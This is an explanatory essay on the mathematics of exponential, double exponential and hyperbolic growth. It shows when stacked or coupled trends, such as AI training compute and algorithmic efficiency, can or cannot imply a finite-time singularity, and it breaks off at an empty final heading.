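# Do hyperbolic growth models imply a finite-time singularity, or do stacked exponential trends only raise the rate of growth?

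## Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

In hyperbolic growth, a quantity accelerates so strongly as it gets larger that, in the model, it passes every finite level before a particular date. Mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity, or a blow-up. Exponential growth, such as compound interest, also accelerates, but the quantity remains finite at every future date. Researchers have fitted both kinds of curve to world population, economic output, computing power and the abilities of AI systems, and technology forecasts often shift from one kind to the other. Whether a forecast can include a singularity depends on which curve the forecaster assumes.

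The relative growth rate (g) of a quantity is the rate at which it changes divided by its size. If g stays constant, the quantity grows exponentially, as b^t, where b is the factor by which it multiplies in each unit of time. The doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double at its current relative growth rate, is 0.69/g, where 0.69 is approximately the natural logarithm of 2. Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). At 1% a year, the account doubles in about 70 years, whether it holds ten dollars or ten million.

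Moore's law is the standard technological example of exponential growth, but people quote it with different doubling times. Felten uses a doubling of computer speed and capacity every 18 months, or about 60% growth a year. Business Insider quotes Gordon Moore as saying that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 24 months, or 41% a year. Over fifty years, Felten's version gives roughly a ten-billion-fold increase and Moore's about a 34-million-fold increase. These differ by a factor of about 300, but neither version reaches infinity in a finite time.

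The Oxford researcher Toby Ord defines growth as superexponential when it eventually overtakes every exponential, however large the base. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) warns that a rising growth rate does not prove that a quantity will reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, then 30%, and so on. The curve is roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. After ten years it reaches a number with 313 digits, which is absurdly large for any physical quantity but still finite.

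### Three curves from the same start

The table compares three quantities that start at 1 with an initial doubling time of two years. The exponential is 2^(t/2). The double exponential, an exponential of an exponential, is exp(2^(t/2) − 1). The hyperbola is C/(T − t), where C and T must both be 2.885 years to match the starting value and doubling time.

| Year | Exponential: size | Doubling time (years) | Double exponential: size | Doubling time (years) | Hyperbola: size | Doubling time (years) |
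|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.51 | 1.41 | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.72 | 1 | 3.26 | 0.61 |
| 2.5 | 2.38 | 2 | 3.97 | 0.84 | 7.49 | 0.27 |
| 2.8 | 2.64 | 2 | 5.15 | 0.76 | 34 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 0.5 | none | none |
| 10 | 32 | 2 | 2.9 × 10^13 | 0.06 | none | none |
| 20 | 1,024 | 2 | about 10^444 | 0.002 | none | none |

Doubling times distinguish the three curves more clearly than sizes do. The exponential's doubling time is constant. The double exponential's halves every two years, to 23 days by year 10 and 17 hours by year 20, but it never reaches zero, so every doubling still takes some time. The hyperbola's doubling time falls linearly, by 0.69 years each year, and reaches zero at T. After T, the formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless.

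The difference comes from how the relative growth rate, g, responds to size. In hyperbolic growth, g is proportional to size, so when the quantity is a thousand times larger, so is its growth rate. In double exponential growth, g rises only with the logarithm of size, so a thousandfold increase in size raises the growth rate about eightfold. In exponential growth, g doesn't depend on size. Felten writes that a literal singularity requires a doubling time that shrinks and "eventually goes to zero", and that ordinary superexponential growth does not meet this requirement. Going by the table, the requirement should specify that the doubling time reaches zero at a finite date, because the double exponential's doubling time also tends to zero, but only as time goes to infinity.

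A hyperbolic process can look slow, and stay below an exponential, for nearly all of its history. With the same starting size but T set at 20 years, the hyperbola has an initial doubling time of almost 14 years. By year 18 it has reached 10, while the exponential in the table has reached 512. It overtakes the exponential only about a week before T.

### What a chart can and cannot separate

On a chart with linear axes, the three curves look alike. Each appears flat for a long time, then bends and becomes nearly vertical, because the vertical scale has to fit the latest value and earlier values look small beside it. In a twenty-year plot of the exponential above, the tenth year is at 3% of the chart's height, and the last two years fill the top half.

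Kevin Kelly used this effect to argue against the whole idea of a technological singularity in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 post in The Technium, his online book in progress. Kelly observed that extending an exponential by another ten years makes the part that looked vertical turn flat, while a new vertical part appears at the new end. The "singularity" therefore seems near whatever date the chart ends on. This refutes any argument that infers a singularity from the steepness of an exponential. It does not apply to a true hyperbola, whose vertical line stays at T however the chart is drawn, so extending the chart is a way to distinguish the two curves.

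On a logarithmic chart, where each equal step upwards multiplies the value by the same factor, an exponential is a straight line whose slope depends on its base. A double exponential and a hyperbola both curve upwards. Only the hyperbola goes to infinity at a finite time, but the two curves can be hard to tell apart over a limited stretch of data.

Plotting 1/x makes a hyperbola easier to recognize. Since x is C/(T − t), its reciprocal is (T − t)/C, a straight line that slopes down and crosses zero at T. For the hyperbola in the table, the reciprocals at years 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.65 and 0.31, and extending a straight line through them gives the blow-up date. The exponential's reciprocals (1, 0.71, 0.50) flatten out above zero. The double exponential's eventually do too, but they begin 1, 0.66, 0.37, and in the first year the double exponential and the hyperbola differ by barely 1%, a gap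 that ordinary measurement error would hide. The method also assumes the simplest kind of hyperbola. If the true curve is C/(T − t)^q with q other than 1, the plot of 1/x bends as well.

Charts with a logarithmic time axis can mislead. Kelly's post reproduced one from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which showed a straight line through the major events of evolution and technology, and extended the line to put the singularity at the present day. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called the extension "utterly invalid". He argued that one can extend a straight line on a logarithmic plot only if the time axis is linear and the technologies needed to continue the trend are available. He was right about the axis. If it counts years before the present on a logarithmic scale, the present lies infinitely far along it, and whoever drew the chart has chosen the end date.

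Kurzweil's figures for computer power are too few and too coarse to distinguish double exponential from hyperbolic growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he says that computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year by the time of writing. He takes this as double exponential growth. But a doubling time that falls from 3 to 2 to 1 at roughly even intervals is falling linearly, as it does in hyperbolic growth, and it would reach zero around 2050. A double exponential over the same span would give 3, 1.7 and 1, which are the same figures when rounded to whole years.

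### What people mean by "singularity"

Most of those who popularized the word "singularity" did not mean a blow-up, although the term comes from mathematics. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, used the word for the creation of intelligence greater than human. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called this "a point where our models must be discarded", meaning that prediction fails there. He also described the runaway as "exponential", which taken literally rules out a blow-up. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained the analogy with mathematics, where a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost and "not necessarily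 a place where anything becomes infinite".

In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil also says that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past although the density there is finite. He grants that an exponential looks the same everywhere along its length, but says that its effect on the world changes. Only a few thousand specialists noticed when the early Arpanet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, while the internet's later growth from 10 million to 80 million, on a curve of the same shape, changed daily life. His appendix works out growth laws that reach infinity in a finite time, but he sets them aside, partly because he judges that the trends fit a double exponential and partly because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

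His famous date is therefore a different kind of date from T. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 humans will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold", which is about thirty doublings. The date marks when a curve that stays finite crosses a chosen level, and choosing another level moves it. The exponential in the table passes a thousand in year 20 and a million in year 40. The hyperbola passes a thousand about one day before T and a million about a minute and a half before it, so the choice of level hardly changes the date. A forecaster who treats a threshold date on an exponential as equally sharp is claiming too much precision.

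Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of "singularity". The broadest, accelerating change, covers both exponential and superexponential growth. Self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion (smarter systems building still smarter ones) and the emergence of superintelligence describe a mechanism or an outcome without specifying the growth curve. The prediction horizon, which is Vinge's sense, and the phase transition to a new form of organisation don't specify it either. In a complexity disaster, growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics. In the inflexion-point sense, progress follows an S-shaped curve and the singularity is the moment when it stops accelerating and starts to slow, which is nearly the opposite of growth that becomes infinite in finite time.

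Only the ninth meaning, infinite progress, has the rate of progress in some domain go to infinity in finite time. Sandberg writes, "Few, if any, hold this to be plausible". The one possible exception he finds is the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted an infinite store of information at the final collapse of the universe, and even that would take infinitely long as experienced from inside. Ord, writing in 2026, is likewise unsure whether anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense of the term (rapid change with unpredictable consequences), a moderate sense (the intelligence explosion) and a "very strict" sense in which speed and intelligence become infinite. He adopts the moderate sense because physical law limits any such process, though he thinks it could still go far beyond human ability before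 reaching the limit.

### Two claims about the curves

Despite these disclaimers, some writing still conflates exponential and hyperbolic growth. *Machines of Loving Grace* derives the name "singularity" from a function that has "shot off toward infinity", then describes the evidence for it as an exponential trend. A *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* says accelerating intelligence creates "exponential or hyperbolic growth", without distinguishing the two. The blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* does distinguish them. It rejects exponentials for AI trends because they never reach infinity in finite time, and chooses a hyperbola because a singularity needs a function that does. But fitting a hyperbola produces a date whatever the data look like, so the post gets a date because of the formula it chose.

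A hyperbolic model implies a date at which the modelled quantity becomes infinite, because the denominator of C/(T − t) reaches zero at T. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, applies this idea to world history. It says that if superexponential growth is a good model of the past, then in projection "the human system will go infinite in finite time", as in a 1960 forecast of infinite population in 2026. That wording is too broad, because a double exponential is also superexponential but stays finite at every date. It is open to dispute whether anything in the world grows hyperbolically for reasons that would continue to operate right up to T and, if they would not, what T represents. Sandberg argues that an infinity in a growth model probably marks the point where the model stops applying, as the infinities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity do. Ord adds that a hyperbola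 could still describe a very large range of growth correctly before it failed.

The other claim is that stacking exponential trends only raises the base. If chips double in performance per dollar every two years, and spending on them also doubles every two years, the computing power bought doubles every year. The annual growth factor rises from 1.41 to 2, but growth is still an ordinary exponential, with no finite-time singularity. This example assumes that neither trend affects the other's rate. If better chips also shortened the time needed to design the next ones, the relative growth rate would depend on the level of the technology, and because of this feedback growth would no longer be an ordinary exponential.

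## What happens when exponential trends are added, multiplied or chained

The relative growth rate g of a quantity x equals the rate of change of its natural logarithm, ln x. Adding up g from time 0 to time T therefore gives the total rise in ln x, and undoing the logarithm gives

x(T) = x(0) exp(∫₀ᵀ g dt)

Because x starts at a finite size, it can become infinite at time T only if the integral of its growth rate g from 0 to T is infinite. If g never exceeds some finite ceiling G, that integral is at most GT, so x(T) is at most x(0)e^(GT), which is finite however large G is. For example, continuous growth at G = 10 a year multiplies a quantity by about 22,000 every year and by about 10^87 in twenty years, but the quantity remains finite at every date.

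In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the AI governance organisation GovAI applies the same argument to a model of automated AI research. Tadepalli shows that if the proportional growth rate of technology never exceeds a fixed limit, the level of technology grows at most exponentially and cannot become infinite in finite time.

Popular writing on the singularity often misses that a quantity growing at a constant exponential rate stays finite at every date. In *When will the technological singularity occur?*, the physicist Christopher Baird (2013) describes the usual inference that if the power of technology doubles every two years, it must eventually become "effectively infinite". Baird replies that technology isn't doubling every two years, that trends end, and that physics and human intelligence set limits. But the inference fails even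 without those objections, because doubling every two years is a constant growth rate.

An unbounded growth rate is necessary for a finite-time singularity but not sufficient. In Ord's example of monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, the growth rate g is about 0.1t, with t in months. It eventually passes any level, but its integral, 0.05t², is finite at every date, so there is no singularity. The resulting curve, e^(0.05t²), treats each month's percentage as a continuous rate and reaches 1,340 times the starting size after a year. Multiplying by 1.1, then 1.2, then 1.3, and so on gives 310 times.

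A quantity x can stay finite even if its growth rate g becomes infinite on a particular date. Suppose g = 1/√(T − t), with T four years away. The doubling time falls from 1.4 years to zero at T, but the integral of g up to T is 4, so x grows to e^4, or about 55, times its starting size. For the hyperbola x = 1/(T − t), g is also 1/(T − t), and its integral is ln(T/(T − t)), which goes to infinity. The condition on doubling times in Felten's CITP post therefore needs tightening again. The doubling time must reach zero at a finite date and fall fast enough on the way to make the integral of g infinite. This happens if the doubling time is proportional to the time remaining, but x stays finite if the doubling time is proportional to the 0.99th power of the time remaining.

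### Products

When two trends multiply, their growth rates add, because ln(xy) = ln x + ln y. Their bases multiply, since 5^t × 3^t = 15^t. The reciprocals of their doubling times add, so the product's doubling time D satisfies 1/D = 1/D₁ + 1/D₂.

The standard example in AI is effective compute, the physical computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. A common round figure for algorithmic efficiency is 3x a year, a doubling every 7.6 months. At these rates, effective compute grows 15x a year, doubles every 3.1 months, and would rise about 760,000-fold in five years. Its relative growth rate stays constant at 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71 a year, so by the integral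 above, effective compute remains finite at every date.

Training compute is the product of spending and the computing performance each dollar buys. According to Epoch AI, the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5x a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2x a year, close to the measured 5x growth in training compute, although the figures don't cover exactly the same years.

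Splitting a trend into factors also helps show which parts of it can't last. Epoch AI finds that the duration of frontier training runs has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic, a limit the trend reaches around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If duration stopped growing and nothing replaced it, training compute would grow 3.6x a year instead of 5x, and effective compute 10.7x instead of 15x. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. Even with runs lengthening 1.4x a year, that supports 3.5x annual growth in training compute. To sustain 5x, the largest run must use chips better each year or take a rising share of the world's supply, which cannot exceed 100%.

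The rule that stacking only raises the base holds for a fixed number of trends. If new trends keep starting, the growth rate keeps rising. Ord's sequence could arise this way, with a new trend of 10% a month starting every month and all the earlier ones continuing. The product is superexponential even though no trend affects any other. It doesn't reach a singularity in finite time, because only finitely many trends have started by any given date.

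### How uncertain the 15x figure is

The compute factor is known more precisely than the other. Epoch AI estimates it at 5x, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Its earlier study, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, used data to May 2024 and also estimated 5x for frontier language models after mid-2020, but with a wider interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses about 5x. These figures are averages over several years, and Epoch AI noted in an early 2026 essay that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

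Efficiency is much harder to measure. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates, with the compute needed for a given result halving every 8, 6 and 7.5 months, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The 8-month figure is Epoch AI's measurement of training compute. The 6-month figure is based on a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. The 7.5-month figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measures the cost of running models, not training them. It finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5x to 10x a year. To isolate the algorithmic part (about 3x), it looks only at open models, to exclude the effects of competition, and applies the product rule in reverse by dividing out the fall in hardware prices.

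Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compiles estimates of training efficiency whose central values run from 3x to 20x a year, with error bars from about 1.1x to 300x. Its best guess, which includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The author says this guess might be somewhat arbitrary. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher estimate. For each capability level, it measures how fast the minimum training compute used to reach that level fell, then averages the rates across levels with subjective weights.

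Tadepalli's estimate is at the low end, about 2.5x a year with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. He gives half the weight to the price-based estimate, because his model requires the efficiency of running AI systems, and half to three estimates based on training. His figure therefore isn't directly comparable to the others, though people often put all of them into the same product.

Part of the spread comes from fitting lines to very few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that capability at a fixed training budget rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own scale, with a median around 0.4. In one comparison, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Epoch AI treats this result as an obvious outlier.

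With training compute held at 5x a year, the estimates give very different rates for effective compute:

| Source of the efficiency figure | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5x | 12.5x | 3.3 |
| Common round figure | 3x | 15x | 3.1 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2x to 6x | 10x to 30x | 3.6 to 2.4 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10x (2x to 50x) | 50x (10x to 250x) | 2.1 (3.6 to 1.5) |
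| MIRI | 60x | 300x | 1.5 |

After five years, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about eight million. That difference matters a great deal for practical forecasts, but it doesn't affect whether there is a singularity, because every row has a constant growth rate.

A more serious problem is that the two factors may not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design at different scales of training. Epoch AI reports that, in this comparison, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Between those two points, the gain grows roughly as compute to the power 0.42. At that rate, a fivefold increase in compute would double measured efficiency without any new invention.

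The dependence of efficiency on compute doesn't create a blow-up, because the growth rate of efficiency depends on how fast compute is growing, not on how much there is. If efficiency varies as C^0.42, where C is compute, then effective compute varies as C^1.42. When C grows 5x a year, effective compute grows 9.8x a year, which is still exponential. But the dependence does make it unsafe to extend the two trends separately. If compute growth slowed to 3.6x a year because training runs had stopped getting longer, efficiency growth would slow as well, and effective compute would grow about 9x a year instead of the 10.7x worked out above.

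It is also doubtful that efficiency has improved steadily. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gain at 2023 levels of compute, on a log scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and most of the rest to one later change in the balance between model size and training data. Tadepalli notes that without the gains that depend on scale, the study's 6,930-fold improvement over 2012–2023 shrinks to about 2.6-fold, or 9% a year. The "3x a year" figure may therefore be an average over a couple of large steps whose value rose as training runs grew. However, the experiments were small, and the study extrapolates about five orders of magnitude to reach frontier scale.

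### Sums

When several exponential trends are added, the total's growth rate is the average of their growth rates, each weighted by that trend's current share of the total. The total therefore never grows faster than its fastest-growing trend.

The growth rate g still rises, because faster terms gain share at the expense of slower ones. It increases at a rate equal to the variance of the terms' growth rates, again weighted by share, which is positive as long as at least two of the rates differ. Any such sum therefore curves upwards on a logarithmic chart, as a hyperbola does, until the fastest term makes up nearly all of the total and g levels off.

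The sum 100e^(0.01t) + e^(0.1t) combines a large quantity growing at 1% a year with a small one growing at 10%. The small one is 1% of the total at the start and overtakes the large one around t = 51. The table gives 1/g as well as the growth rate g, because for any hyperbola C/(T − t)^q, 1/g is (T − t)/q, a straight line that reaches zero at T for any q. The last column gives the straight line through the values of 1/g at t = 0 and t = 50.

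| t | Total | g | 1/g | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 0.011 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| 25 | 141 | 0.018 | 56.2 | 55.4 |
| 50 | 313 | 0.053 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 63 | 732 | 0.077 | 13.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 22,298 | 0.099 | 10.1 | none |

The line predicts a singularity at t = 63. The true value then is about 730, little more than twice its value at t = 50, and g is still rising toward its limit of 0.1. An analyst who checked the line at the midpoint of the data, t = 25, would find it accurate to within 1.5%. The line is about 6% too low at t = 10 and 15% too high at t = 40, but errors of that size are easy to overlook in noisy historical data. The timing of the data makes the mistake easier still, because they end near t = 50, when the two terms are about equal and the growth rate of their sum is rising fastest.

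This could happen in an economy where a small, fast-growing industry overtakes a large, slow-growing one. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled world economic history as a series of exponential growth modes. The fast term may also slow down after it takes over. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but that the training compute of the largest ones grew only about 5x a year after mid-2020. Epoch AI suggests that language models started from a low base and that their growth slowed once they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds.

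### Chains of technologies

Technologies also replace one another. Each improves quickly and then levels off, following an S-curve, and its successor continues the improvement. AI chips show this pattern on a small scale. Their performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The average growth of 49% a year includes both the flat period and the jump.

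Whether a chain of technologies can reach infinite performance in a finite time depends on how long each technology lasts. Suppose every technology improves performance tenfold before its successor takes over. If each one lasts ten years, performance grows tenfold a decade, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the nth technology lasts 10/n years, the durations are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. They shrink towards zero, but their sum still grows without limit, so only finitely many technologies fit before any date. The chain would complete 82 technologies in the first fifty years and 12,366 in the first hundred, which makes the growth roughly double exponential. If each technology lasts half as long as the one before, the durations add up to twenty years. Infinitely many technologies fit into that time, and performance goes to infinity at year 20. At each changeover, this chain lies exactly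 on a hyperbola, with performance proportional to 1/(20 − t)^3.32, where t is the number of years since the start.

Ord's Zeno condition requires infinitely many steps to fit into a finite time. He derives it for rounds of AI self-improvement, but the arithmetic is the same for any sequence of steps. He also requires the total improvement to be unbounded. If the nth technology multiplied performance by 1 + 1/n², an infinite chain of technologies completed within twenty years would raise performance by a factor of only 3.7.

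It is hard to tell from a chain's history whether it will blow up. In both of the last two examples, the first technology lasts ten years and the second five. The third lasts 3.3 years in one and 2.5 in the other, so after more than seventeen years and a thousandfold improvement, the two histories differ only by ten months in how long the third technology lasts. If a new technology always needs some minimum time, whether for research, building factories or replacing equipment already in use, the Zeno condition fails and there is no blow-up, however large the improvement from each link.

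### A hyperbola made of exponentials

There is one exact exception to the rule that a sum of exponentials stays finite. For any t before T,

1/(T − t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−s(T − t)) ds

The expression inside the integral equals e^(−sT) × e^(st), an exponential with growth rate s and starting size e^(−sT). The hyperbola is a continuous mixture of ordinary exponentials that don't affect one another. (Other hyperbolas C/(T − t)^q need only an extra weight proportional to s^(q − 1).) The earlier rule doesn't apply because the mixture's growth rates have no maximum. Faster components, tiny at first, make up a growing share of the total, and the average growth rate across the mixture at time t is exactly 1/(T − t).

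A mixture of exponentials can follow a hyperbola all the way to its singularity, at time T, only if the growth rates of its components have no upper limit. Suppose T is 20 years away and the mixture leaves out every component that grows faster than a continuous rate of 1 a year, or a factor of 2.7 a year. The truncated mixture stays within 1% of the hyperbola until 4.6 years before T. At T, where the hyperbola is infinite, the mixture has grown to only 20 times its starting size, and it then keeps growing at a rate that approaches 1 a year.

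In practice, the mixture will always lack its fastest-growing components. In the full mixture, a component that doubles every day would have to start with a weight of about 10^(−2,200), and faster components would have to start smaller still. Populations, computers and factories come in whole units, so nothing that small could exist in them. The identity therefore gives no reason to expect a real sum of trends to reach infinity in finite time. However, it is good evidence that a long stretch of apparently hyperbolic data does not prove feedback, because a wide enough spread of independent exponentials can produce the same curve.

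The same integral can produce a singularity when a forecaster is uncertain about the growth rate. Suppose a quantity grows exponentially, and the forecaster gives its continuous growth rate an exponential probability distribution with a mean of 1 a year. The average of the forecast sizes, relative to the start, is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year even though the quantity stays finite forever in every scenario. The median forecast has only doubled by then. Estimates of AI efficiency are uncertain enough for this to matter. Tadepalli uses a log-normal distribution for the rate of efficiency progress, which makes the mean level of future efficiency infinite after any length of time, however short. This doesn't affect his results, because his analysis never takes that mean, but anyone who projects efficiency forward from such a distribution should report the median.

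### Stacking and coupling

In all of these stacks, one can write down the growth rate for every future date without knowing how large the quantity will be. This is no longer possible when the trends are coupled. In the models that Ord reviews, the amount of AI research labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, and that labour raises efficiency, so its growth rate depends partly on how much labour there already is. As a result, x and the integral of g depend on each other.

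In the effective-compute example, suppose training compute keeps growing at 5x a year and efficiency starts at 3x a year, but efficiency's growth rate rises in proportion to effective compute. Effective compute would then go to infinity in less than seven months. This assumption is extreme and makes no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. On the first day, the stacked and coupled versions have the same two factors and the same growth of 15x a year, so more precise estimates of current growth wouldn't distinguish them. That would require measuring how efficiency's growth rate responds when effective compute rises.

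## When feedback produces a blow-up

The simplest equation with feedback makes a quantity's speed of growth proportional to some power of its current size:

dx/dt = k x^p

Here k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. Dividing by x gives the relative growth rate, g = k x^(p − 1). If p = 1, g equals k at every size and growth is exponential. As x rises, g rises if p is above 1 and falls if p is below 1.

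To solve the equation, move the x terms to one side, as x^(−p) dx = k dt, and integrate from the starting size x₀. For any p other than 1, this gives

1/x^(p − 1) = 1/x₀^(p − 1) − k(p − 1)t

If p is above 1, the right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes. It reaches zero, and x becomes infinite, at

T = 1/(k(p − 1)x₀^(p − 1))

The solution is the hyperbola C/(T − t)^q, with q = 1/(p − 1). Because kx₀^(p − 1) is the initial relative growth rate, T is also about 1.44/(p − 1) times the initial doubling time. The table uses k = 0.347 a year and x₀ = 1, so every row starts with a doubling time of two years.

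| p | Size after 2 years | Size after 10 years | Blow-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.26 | none | 2.9 years |
| 1.1 | 2.05 | about 70 | 29 years |
| 1.01 | 2.00 | 34 | 288 years |
| 1 | 2.00 | 32 | never |
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 20 | never |

With p = 1.1, the quantity is only about twice as large as the exponential after ten years, but its doubling time has fallen from 2 years to 1.3. By year 20 it has reached about 135,000, against 1,024 for the exponential. By year 28 it is near 2 × 10^15, and it becomes infinite about ten months later.

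*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) applies the p = 2 case to AI. In the model, human engineers improve AI exponentially until it matches them, and AI then takes over the engineering. Kendiukhov assumes that AI doubles every 18 months and starts 100 times below the human level. It reaches that level in ten years and becomes infinite 2.2 years later. A tenfold error in the starting gap moves the date by less than five years, so Kendiukhov considers the result robust. But the date depends far more on p. With the same growth rate at the takeover, AI becomes infinite 22 years after it if p = 1.1, and 216 years after it if p = 1.01. We can't infer p from growth before the takeover because, as Kendiukhov points out, some value of k will match today's growth rate whatever the feedback turns out to be.

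### The general condition

Feedback need not follow a power law. If dx/dt = f(x), the time needed to climb a small step dx is dx/f(x), and the time needed to climb all the way to infinity is

T = ∫ dx/f(x), from x₀ to ∞

A blow-up occurs exactly when this integral converges, provided f is positive over the whole range of integration. Ord calls the convergence requirement the blow-up condition.

The condition is easier to see by counting doublings. With p = 1.1 and the values in the table, the first doubling takes 1.93 years and each later one takes 6.7% less time than the last, so infinitely many fit into 29 years. The double exponential from the first section, exp(2^(t/2) − 1), obeys dx/dt = 0.347x(1 + ln x), and its nth doubling takes roughly 2.9/n years for large n. Those times add up without limit, as they did for the technologies that lasted 10/n years each, so there is no blow-up.

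Ord describes a family of such cases. If f(x) is x ln x, the solution is a double exponential. If f(x) is x ln x ln(ln x), it is a triple exponential, and each further logarithmic factor adds another exponential. None of these solutions blows up, but raising the last factor of f(x) to any power above 1 produces a singularity. Sandberg gives an example from the roboticist Hans Moravec, dx/dt = x(1 + (ln x)²), whose solution from x₀ = 1 is exp(tan t). Multiplying the right-hand side by 0.347 puts the blow-up at 4.5 years, and removing the square on the logarithm prevents it.

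The usual power law, dx/dt = kx^p, excludes growth whose rate rises without limit but never reaches a finite-time singularity. Under this law, the growth rate can rise without limit only if p is above 1, and any p above 1 gives a singularity at a finite time T. Fitting the law to accelerating data therefore gives a blow-up date by assumption, even if the true process is a double exponential.

More precise data wouldn't necessarily expose the error. The function x ln x is larger than x^1.01 from about x = 3 until x reaches roughly 10^281, so over any measurable range, the curve that stays finite grows faster than the one that blows up. Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up without a strong assumption about the form of f. Finding that growth responds more than proportionally to size is therefore limited evidence for a blow-up.

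A blow-up also requires f to stay positive. Sandberg describes a model of city growth in which wealth creation rises faster than population, while upkeep rises in proportion to population. Such a system can have an exponent above 1 and still shrink. With dx/dt = 0.347x² − 0.4x, a quantity that starts at 1 shrinks towards zero, while one that starts at 1.2 becomes infinite after about eight years.

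### Coupled trends

Feedback can also pass through a second quantity. Suppose x is the level of a technology, y is the computing power available to its researchers, and dx/dt = axy. Both start at 1, and a is 0.347 a year. If y doubles every two years independently of x, then x is exp(2^(t/2) − 1), the double exponential from the first section, which is finite at every date.

If the technology also speeds up the growth of computing power, then dy/dt = bxy, with b also 0.347. The two quantities stay equal, so dx/dt becomes 0.347x², and both blow up after 2.9 years. As in the effective-compute example, the one-way and two-way versions start with the same levels and growth rates.

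In this system, weakening the return link only postpones the blow-up. If b is a hundredth of a, so that y initially grows by about a third of 1% a year, the blow-up time T is 13.4 years. If b is a ten-thousandth of a, T is 27 years.

But some two-way links never produce a blow-up. If dx/dt = ay and dy/dt = bx, each quantity adds to the other, and both settle into exponential growth at a rate of √(ab). The input–output models that Sandberg reviews behave similarly. Every industry buys from the others and all output goes back into expansion, but the ratios between industries approach constant values, and so does the growth rate. A blow-up requires the relative growth rate to keep rising as the level rises.

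In Kurzweil's model of accelerating returns, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself and to the resources devoted to computation. Those resources grow exponentially regardless of how much knowledge there is, so knowledge grows as a double exponential. Sandberg asks why knowledge wouldn't also increase the resources, and argues that any positive feedback of this kind would produce a singularity. He is right to question the assumption that resources grow independently, but some positive feedback doesn't produce a singularity. If resources rose only with the logarithm of knowledge, x, the equation would be dx/dt = kx ln x, and x would stay finite at every finite time.

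In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff modeled a feedback loop between computing progress and the number of researchers. In his model, as Sandberg presents it, constant spending buys machine researchers at the going price of computing, and the growth rate of computing per dollar is proportional to the size of the research community, human and machine. Computing per dollar initially doubles every four years. If the first year's budget is enough to double the research community at the starting price, the blow-up comes in under five years. With a hundredth of that budget, it takes about 21 years.

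### Population and ideas

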